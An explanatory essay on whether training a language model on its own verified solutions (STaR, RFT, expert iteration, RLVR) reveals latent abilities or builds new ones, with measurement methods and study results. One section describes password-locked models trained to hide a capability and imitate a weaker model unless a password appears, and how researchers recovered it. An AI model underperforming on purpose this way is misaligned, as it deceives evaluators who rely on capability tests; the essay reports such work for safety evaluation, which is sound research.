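# Does training a language model on its own correct solutions reveal old abilities or build new ones?

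## Training a language model on its own checked answers

In self-training, developers give a language model problems with known answers, collect many attempts at each, use a program to discard the failed attempts, and train the model on the rest. Scores on mathematics and programming tests often rise sharply, even though no stronger model or human expert wrote the solutions. STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM work this way, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers disagree about whether the training builds a new ability or makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

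### The base model, sampling and the verifier

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model, a neural network, gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimising −Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it), averaged over the training text. A base model is the network after pretraining and before any further training.

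Base models continue text rather than answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Researchers therefore usually put a few solved examples in the prompt, so that the model continues with another worked solution. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used eight examples because their base models could not reliably follow a question without them. A base model's low score can therefore come from a poor prompt as easily as from a missing skill.

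To produce text, the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 0, the model always picks the more likely token. A low temperature is best for a single attempt, while raising it makes a batch of attempts more varied. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems, used temperature 0 for single attempts and 0.7 for batches of a hundred.

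The attempts that matter for self-training contain written reasoning, the intermediate steps before the final answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so a longer solution lets it use more computation to reach the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to state the answer directly, it scored 5.2% on GSM8K, compared with 20.6% when fine-tuned to write the steps first.

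A verifier is a program that marks a finished solution right or wrong. For a word problem, it compares the final number with the answer key, and for code, it runs the candidate program against a set of tests. (Cobbe and colleagues use "verifiers" in their title to mean neural networks that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct.) A verifier that checks only the final number can accept a solution whose method is wrong but reaches the right number by luck.

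### One round on one problem

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each and shares them equally among 16 people. The correct answer is 6 cookies per person. Suppose a base model, with a few solved examples in its prompt, produces the following eight attempts, which are invented for illustration.

| Attempt | Steps | Final answer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | right |
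| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | wrong |
| 3 | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 | 1.5 | wrong |
| 4 | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 × 4 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | right |
| 5 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | wrong |
| 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | wrong |
| 7 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 | 96 | wrong |
| 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 98; 98 ÷ 16 = 6.125 | 6.125 | wrong |

The developers add attempts 1 and 4 to the training set and discard the other six. They do the same for thousands of other problems, then fine-tune the model on all the solutions they kept. Fine-tuning here uses the pretraining objective again, on a small, chosen set of texts. It raises the probability of each token in the kept solutions, given the problem and the tokens before it. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that favours converting dozens into single cookies before dividing can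 carry over to problems about eggs or crates. The developers then sample new solutions from the updated model. Perhaps five of eight attempts at Beth's problem now succeed, the new training set is larger, and the next round begins.

A problem on which all eight attempts fail contributes nothing to training. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) noticed this limit early and tried to get around it in *STaR*. The verifier would also keep an attempt that reached the right answer by luck, such as one that got 6 by simply adding the 4 and the 2 in the problem.

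Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran this loop on GSM8K with a base model of 70 billion parameters. They drew 96 complete solutions per problem, kept those with the right final answer, fine-tuned, and repeated for up to five rounds. The only human-written reasoning they used was five worked examples in the prompt. The share of test problems with a wrong final answer fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, both measured by majority vote over 96 samples. Human annotators read solutions from the trained model that had reached the right answer and found at least one faulty step in about a fifth of them. That estimate is rough (8% to 32%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object), but it means that the gain in correct answers overstates the gain in correct reasoning.

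### Where the loop comes from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced this loop, under the name expert iteration, before it was used on language models. The paper tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. The system combined an apprentice, a neural network that proposed moves without looking ahead, with an expert, a tree search. The search simulated 10,000 continuations from the current position, favoring moves that had done well so far, and then chose the move it had explored most.

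Each iteration ran as follows:

1. The apprentice played games against itself, which supplied a set of positions.
2. The expert searched each of these positions and recorded how it had divided its simulations among the possible moves.
3. A new apprentice learned to reproduce that division from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice went into the search as a guide, by way of a bonus for the moves it rated highly, and this made a stronger expert for the next iteration.

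The fourth step keeps the process from stalling at the level of the first expert. An apprentice trained to imitate plain tree search played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When that apprentice guided the search, the guided version beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Guiding the search made it about half as fast, but the added strength did not come from more computation, since doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without any search, beat the experts of earlier iterations. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program with hand-built knowledge of Hex, when each side had 10,000 search iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same algorithm.

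Expert iteration built a new skill at Hex, since the system started with only the rules. The skill came from the search, which could try out moves under the exact rules of the game and see who won. Anthony and colleagues stressed that search can find strong sequences of moves very different from anything the network would have played.

Language-model versions of expert iteration still alternate between producing better outputs and imitating them, but they usually drop the tree search. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, and Uesato and colleagues call their own method expert iteration. In the main loop of Uesato and colleagues, the "expert" is the current model, sampled 96 times, plus a filter. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses the name for an equally simple loop that shortens formal mathematical proofs. The model samples four simplifications of each proof,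 and the compiler for the proof language Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model is then fine-tuned on the shortest valid proof if it is at least a fifth shorter than the original.

Some language-model versions do use search. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) kept a best-first search over proof steps, along with a learned estimate of which unfinished proofs were promising, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses search to produce training material. But in the common version, the current model writes every solution in the training set from start to finish without outside help. The success in Hex cannot settle what self-training does for language models, because most language-model versions leave out the search that found new moves in Hex, and because a pretrained model, unlike the Hex network, has already learned a great deal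 of mathematics.

### Measuring with one attempt and with many

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary single-sample accuracy, and pass@k for a large k can be much higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

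Estimating pass@k by drawing k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain only wrong ones, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. Averaging over problems gives the score.

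If one of ten samples is correct and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible batches of five. Of these, C(9, 5) = 126 miss the correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. This makes sense, because a random half of the samples has an even chance of including the correct one. Using the observed success rate of 0.1 to compute 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 0.41, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. For Beth's problem, with two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79.

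The formula assumes that the samples are independent and, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, that n is reasonably large relative to k. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so comparing two models at a single temperature can favor one of them. If all n samples are wrong, the estimate is zero for every k, even though the true chance may not be zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes the more general point that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one.

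Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-billion-parameter model for more passes over the same human-written solutions, its score with one guess kept rising, but its score with a hundred guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had become better at its usual approach to each problem but worse at producing alternatives, a loss that pass@1 alone doesn't show.

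### The question

In the common form of self-training, the model writes every solution and the verifier only filters them, so a natural inference is that the abilities seen after training came from pretraining. Lambert calls a broad version of this view the elicitation interpretation of post-training (the training that follows pretraining). He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a good team can make much faster over a season without replacing it. He expects the view to fit light training better than the compute-heavy training of frontier models. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation if it only increases the reliability of behaviour the base model could already reach. Qu finds published evidence for both sides and doubts that the question has one answer for all base models.

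If a model's reasoning abilities come from pretraining, the base model limits what self-training can achieve, and developers who want a better reasoner should start with the pretraining text. If self-training builds new abilities, more of it could take a model well past that limit.

The answer also matters for safety testing, because evaluators who examine a base model want to know what models trained from it will be able to do. If self-training only makes rare successes common, sampling the base model many times should occasionally turn up anything the trained model will later do reliably. If self-training builds new abilities, failing to find a harmful ability in the base model gives much less assurance that the trained model will lack it. Some developers already include further training in their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy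 under which evaluators fine-tune a model on the capability in question to find out how far it goes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Bansal and colleagues applied RLVR to checkpoints from many stages of pretraining and found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RLVR generally had a higher pass@k after it. They tested models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, with k no higher than 32. This correlation is useful for prediction, but it would appear whether RLVR uncovered abilities the stronger checkpoints already had or built further on them.

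## What it means for an ability to be in the base model already

The reasoning that credits pretraining with the gains from self-training has three premises:

1. The model wrote every solution in its training set.
2. The verifier only chose among those solutions.
3. Training on a selection of its own solutions only makes a model do more often what it already did.

If all three are true, the model could already do everything it does after training, and the gain comes from an ability that pretraining supplied. This is the elicitation argument. Elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do with a given prompt and sampling budget (the number of attempts it gets). The alternative is acquisition, in which the model gains an ability it lacked with the same prompt and budget.

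Premises 1 and 2 describe the common procedure fairly well. People usually write the solved examples in the prompt, so the model's solutions depend partly on human work. The verifier also adds some information by identifying which of the model's attempts were right. But most of the disagreement is about premise 3, especially the words "already did".

### Four senses of "already there"

In the weakest sense, an ability is already in the base model if the model gives a correct solution a probability above zero. The model computes next-token probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total, so no probability is exactly zero. Every string of tokens that fits into the model's input window therefore has some probability, including correct solutions to problems that nobody has solved. This is true even of an untrained network, so by this definition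 self-training could never give a model a new ability.

In a stricter sense, an ability is in the base model only if a correct solution turns up within a realistic number of samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set thresholds for this using 128 samples per problem. If none is correct, the true success rate is probably below 3/128, or about 2.3%, because a model with a higher rate would have a more than 95% chance of at least one success. They treat problems below that rate as beyond the model, and problems with a rate of at least 12.5%, or an average of one success in eight samples, as solvable. Studies that compare base and trained models using many samples per problem (large k), such as Yue and colleagues (2025), also rely on this sense.

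An ability might also count as present if some prompt brings it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

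It is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability in this sense, because nobody can try every prompt. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point to many cases in which people brought out a model's latent capabilities, sometimes long after its release.

Finally, a base model may have the component skills but not the ability to combine them. In the cookie problem, it might correctly convert dozens to single cookies and divide by 16 when given each task separately, yet almost never do both in one solution.

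Philosophers have faced the same difficulty with the word "can" as applied to people. Harding and Sharadin borrow from that literature in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* and propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the sampling procedure and other machinery around it as background conditions. On their account, one success in a thousand attempts would not be a capability, because it is not reliable. A claim that the base model "can" solve a problem would also be incomplete without the background conditions.

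### One result, several verdicts

Wang and colleagues give an example that shows how much the answer depends on the chosen sense. Suppose a problem takes five steps, all of which must be right, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct solution is 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or about 1 in 412. If RLVR raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 1 in 6.

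| Meaning of "already there" | Before training | How the gain counts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above zero | Yes | Elicitation |
| Found within 128 samples | Usually not (27% chance) | Usually acquisition |
| Found within 1,000 samples | Usually (91% chance) | Usually elicitation |
| Brought out by some prompt | Unknown until someone finds such a prompt | Open |
| Component skills present | Yes, at 30% per step | Elicitation of the steps, acquisition of the combination |

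Wang and colleagues regard the ability to solve the whole problem as new because the base model's 0.24% success rate is far below their 2.3% threshold, although they accept that training only amplified the individual steps. They add that the base model would show no successes in 128 samples. That is the most likely outcome, but their numbers imply a 27% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who drew 1,000 samples would probably find one and call the same gain elicitation, so researchers could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether training built something new.

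### How much selection a solution needs

We can treat an ability's presence in the base model as a matter of degree, measured by how much selection it takes to find a correct solution among the model's samples. Picking one item out of 2ⁿ equally likely ones takes n yes-or-no choices, or n bits, so finding a solution with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. That is about 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,000 and about 100 bits for 1 in 10³⁰.

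Suppose a base model produces one correct solution about once in a thousand samples and another about once in 10³⁰. Anyone with a modest computing budget can draw a thousand samples, but drawing 10³⁰ at a million per second would take more than two million times the age of the universe. Describing both solutions as "already in the base model" hides this practical difference.

Bits also add up across steps. In the five-step problem, a step with a 30% success rate takes 1.7 bits and the whole solution takes 8.7. After training, the whole solution takes 2.6. A good prompt can also replace some of the selection. If adding solved examples raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the prompt has replaced nearly 7 of the 10 bits.

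This is an illustration rather than a standard measure, and the numbers depend on the prompt, the temperature and how readily the verifier accepts lucky answers. The elicitation argument is most plausible when a solution is close in this sense, because a single round of sampling from the base model and filtering can find a solution 10 bits away. No feasible amount of filtering will find one 100 bits away, so if the trained model produces such a solution reliably, training must have done more than pick it out of the base model's output.

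### A network that starts with no skill

Training can cross a gap that large. Reinforcement learning has produced good players of Atari video games from networks that started with random parameters and learned by playing, with the score as their only feedback and no search to suggest better moves. Each network made every move it learned from, and the score only marked some moves as better than others. Premises 1 and 2 hold as well here as they do for a language model, yet the random parameters did not supply the skill.

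An invented game shows how the skill builds up. The player must make 30 correct moves in a row, with ten options each time. An untrained network picking at random completes the sequence with probability 1 in 10³⁰, which corresponds to 100 bits. If the game rewarded only the complete sequence, training would never begin. But if it gives a point for each correct move before the first mistake, the network finds the first move after about ten games, and training makes that move a habit. Later games then start from the second move, which the network finds after about ten more. After roughly 300 games, it plays all 30 moves correctly.

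Each stage needed only 3.3 bits of selection. Training stored the result in the parameters, so later stages did not have to find it again. Premise 3 is true of each stage taken alone, since the network already made the right move a tenth of the time before training made it common. But the premise is false of the whole run, because each stage started from a network that earlier stages had changed, and by the end the network reliably played a game that the original would never have produced.

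Generalisation also undermines the premise. New positions keep coming up in a real game, and as with the cookie problem, what the network learns from some positions carries over to others. The trained network can therefore play well in positions that contributed nothing to the selection, including those where the score never identified a good move.

Both effects could occur in a language model. A verifier gives no points for half a solution, but a training set usually mixes easy and hard problems. Training on correct solutions to the easy ones could make the first correct solutions to harder ones more likely, much as the points for early moves did in the game. Whether and how far this happens depends on the problems, the number of rounds and how widely the changes carry over to other problems.

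Defenders of the elicitation argument could reply that the random network gave every winning game a probability above zero, so training only made winning games more frequent. That is true, but by the same standard random parameters already have every skill that any network ever learns. The argument needs a stricter sense of "already did" if it is to show anything specific about pretraining. Premise 3 then becomes an empirical claim that could hold for some training runs and not others.

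### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model differs from the random network mainly in how close it starts to good solutions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something close to this. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. To make this testable, they asked how short a program could be and still bring a given model to a given score. The program has access to the model's weights and may contain a compressed prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Its length, in bits, is the amount of information that the adaptation adds. (These bits measure program length, so they are not comparable with the bits of selection above.)

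On GSM8K, the best score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained weights. With the 32-billion-parameter version, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph) was enough to reach 72.2%. Without any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a model English and arithmetic, so most of what the adapted model used must have come from pretraining. This is good evidence for elicitation on grade-school problems, but weaker evidence about gains near the top of the accuracy scale. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% with a program the size of an image file, but even the largest programs did not do substantially better, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that further gains may take considerably more information.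 They also adapted the models using solutions written by others rather than the model's own samples.

The same measurements suggest that post-training made good performance much easier to reach. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. But the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

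### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers do not know in advance which abilities an ordinary base model has. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding known abilities in models. They fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The default password was a sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. Without the password, the locked model performs like the weak one, but it still has the ability, because the password brings it out. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

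They did this for programming, competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and explaining mistakes in code. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for the programming and mathematics tasks. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution.

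Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also usually unlocked the other areas. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered on both after training on only one, even when each subject had its own password. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so in these cases the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

Greenblatt and colleagues also ran expert iteration on the locked model, which is closer to self-training because it used no demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled 640 solutions without the password, kept the best 64 and fine-tuned the model on them. After 32,000 samples, the model had recovered most of its hidden ability at programming and at explaining mistakes.

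Self-training did worse on MATH. The locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at these problems, so its samples contained too few correct solutions for the filter to find. Self-training also failed on models locked to produce random tokens. In both cases the model had the ability and would have shown it at once if the prompt had included the password. A failed attempt at self-training is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, because correct solutions may just have been too rare in the samples.

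Demonstrations did not always work either. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama 7B's own level but left it short of its hidden level, however many solutions the researchers used. On the code-explanation task, training on even the reference explanations left a large gap. The gap nearly closed when the explanations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, so how a demonstration is written can matter as well as whether it is correct.

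Natural cases may be harder than these. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour directly, which probably made it easier to recover than an ability that a base model learned incidentally. They tested part of this concern on small networks that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that received it later through fine-tuning. Even so, the first group needed only a small number of demonstrations.

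### Telling the two apart by how much training it takes

The locked models recovered after very little training, while a random network has to learn everything. This difference suggests a test for cases where nobody knows whether the ability was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, because the model fails in both cases. They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes in as it learns.

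The calculation starts from how surprising each correct answer is to the model. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Excess description length adds up these costs as the model meets each training example for the first time, then subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (sum of the costs during training) − n × (average cost on new examples after training)

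where n is the number of training examples. Suppose that three examples cost 8, 3 and 1 bits, and the finished model needs 1 bit per new example. The EDL is 12 − 3 = 9 bits. If the model instead needed 1,000 examples with an average cost of 4 bits to reach the same final level, the EDL would be 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000 bits.

A small total suggests that the examples only showed the model which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example can show which kind of answer the task requires. A task with many separate parts takes longer to teach, because the model needs examples of each part before it can do the whole task well.

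*Bits That Count* reports that, in real language models, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

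Given these results, a gain that takes very little training is good evidence of elicitation. A gain that takes a lot of training is harder to interpret, since the locked models show that poor demonstrations or poor samples can keep an existing ability out of reach. There is also no natural cutoff between the two, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one for their own measure. EDL is also difficult to apply to self-training because the theory assumes that the correct answers come from a fixed source, whereas in self-training the model writes its own training solutions, which change as it does.

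## STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

The elicitation argument assumes that the model wrote every solution in its training set. STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and ReST-EM differ in what else goes into training, which can include human solutions, the answer key and samples from other models. The original experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are dated, but the comparisons within each experiment are still informative.

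### STaR

Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, a publicly available base model with 6 billion parameters. One round of STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner) has five steps:

1. Put a few human-written worked examples in front of each training question, and have the model write one solution.
2. Keep the solution if its final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. If the new solution reaches the correct answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the stored question.
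4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the solutions kept.
5. Use the resulting model to write the solutions for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. They added it because the loop otherwise stalls once the model stops solving new questions. The fourth step always returns to the original weights to limit overfitting, so each round builds on the previous one only through the solutions that the latest model writes.

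The STaR paper tested its method on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each. The prompts contained six worked examples for GSM8K and ten for CommonsenseQA.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
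| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR nearly doubled GPT-J's CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, almost matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. But GPT-J also reached 60.0% when trained to give only the answer. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning what kind of option the question writers tend to treat as correct, which doesn't require better reasoning. The filter is also weak on this test because a random guess is right a fifth of the time. In one solution with a correct answer, the reason given for a small dog barking up a tree was that squirrels are not small dogs.

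On GSM8K, the score more than tripled but reached only 10.7% of test problems, while the final training set included solutions to 28.7% of the training problems. One likely reason for the gap is that the model writing the solutions had already trained on many of the same problems in earlier rounds.

### What the hint adds

One CommonsenseQA question asks where people put their grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes an argument for that answer. The training example pairs this argument with the original question, leaving out the hint, as if the model had worked out the answer alone.

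The model wrote every word of the reasoning, so premise 1 is literally true. But it had answered the plain question wrongly, and it wrote this reasoning from a prompt that included the correct answer. Ordinary filtering samples from p(reasoning | question), while rationalization samples from p(reasoning | question, answer). Premise 2 is therefore false for rationalization, because the answer key helps to produce the solution as well as to judge it.

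In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. The model then sometimes ignored its own reasoning and chose the hinted answer. For example, when asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport but answered "train station", the hinted option.

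The benchmark gains depended little on hints. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K, where they supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems. The human examples mattered more, since keeping them in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as sampling raised the CommonsenseQA score without hints from 60.9% to 68.8%.

### Learning addition one digit at a time

Zelikman and colleagues also trained GPT-J to add two numbers of up to five digits each. The model had to work from right to left, writing the digits of the sum so far and the carry on a new line for each column. The prompt contained ten worked sums of the relevant length. Before training, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round with hints raised its two-digit accuracy to 32%. After 16 rounds of STaR, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J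 fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without written steps.

Without hints, the model learned the lengths in order. It generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. This happened because the filter kept only correct solutions, and in early rounds nearly all of those were to the shortest sums. By training on them, the model learned the notation and how to handle a column, which made some correct solutions to longer sums likely enough to appear in the next round. Skill built up in the same way in the 30-move game, but for addition the range of difficulty came from the training set, which contained every length from one to five digits. With hints, the model could learn several lengths at once, because it no longer had to solve a long sum unaided before training on one.

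In another experiment, the researchers added longer sums to the training at around the 20th round, again with hints. The model then solved many 9-digit and 10-digit sums. It had never trained on solutions of that length, so it must have applied the column procedure to new lengths. However, it still failed on other long sums, and training became less stable after the change.

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving through self-training even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that a model needs some reasoning ability for the first round to work. Pretraining has to supply that ability, but GPT-J could still have built new abilities on top of it in later rounds. GPT-2's failure also doesn't prove that it had no relevant skill, since self-training failed on some of the locked models too.

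GPT-J's score of under 1% on two-digit sums is also weak evidence that it couldn't add. The score reflects one attempt per sum, in an unusual notation where any slip counts as a failure. We would also expect the quick rise to 32% if GPT-J could already add, or nearly so. However, that round used hints and 300 training steps on sums drawn from a pool of 10,000. The hint contains every digit of the answer, so the model could copy those digits into its working and fill in only the rest. A correct solution written that way doesn't show that GPT-J could already add.

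### STaR on newer models

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) ran STaR as a baseline on Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them on MATH. The paper argues that STaR harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Because STaR discards wrong attempts, the model never learns what a failed solution looks like and may become overconfident.

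To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and right on 60% of them, the gap for that group is 0.3.

On MATH, STaR raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-4B from 40.7% to 43.2% but nearly tripled its calibration error, from 0.093 to 0.273. This is a serious drawback, but it was not consistent across models or datasets. The error rose slightly for Qwen-3-1.7B and changed by less than 0.02 for the other four models, falling in three of them. On GSM8K, the error for Qwen-3-4B fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

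Accuracy did not reliably improve either. STaR changed the three Llama-3 models' accuracy on MATH by less than 0.2 points and lowered Qwen-3-1.7B's from 41.4% to 38.2%. Yeom and colleagues got better results by also training each model to label its own attempts as correct or incorrect. This cut Llama-3-3B's calibration error from 0.376 to 0.108 and raised its accuracy from 7.6% to 8.6%.

The Qwen-3-4B result also bears on premise 3. Training on selected solutions changed how the model judged its own answers, even though the verifier never scored those judgements. Selecting solutions can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the solutions themselves.

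### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

STaR keeps at most one solution per question in each round. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead drew 100 samples per question in a single round. Their procedure, RFT, also makes much heavier use of human work:

1. Fine-tune a base model on the human-written solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems.
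2. Have this fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each of the same problems, at temperature 0.7.
3. Discard any solution with a wrong answer or a calculation that fails a check in Python.
4. Where several solutions use the same list of equations, keep only one.
5. Add the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tune the original base model on the combined set.

The fourth step would keep both attempts 1 and 4 at Beth's cookie problem, because one starts by multiplying 4 by 2 and the other by multiplying 2 by 12. Yuan and colleagues even count 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different equations, so the number of distinct solutions overstates the number of different ideas.

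They applied RFT to Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models and measured GSM8K accuracy with one answer per problem:

| Model | Eight examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on human solutions | RFT | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.0% | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.6% | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.8% | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.7% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 5.29 |
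| LLaMA-33B | 35.6% | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

Training on human solutions raised LLaMA-7B's score by 24.9 points, and training on the model's own samples added only 5.8 more. Those samples came from a model that had already been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same problems. Premise 1 is therefore false for RFT, and we cannot infer from its scores what the base model could have achieved by training only on its own solutions.

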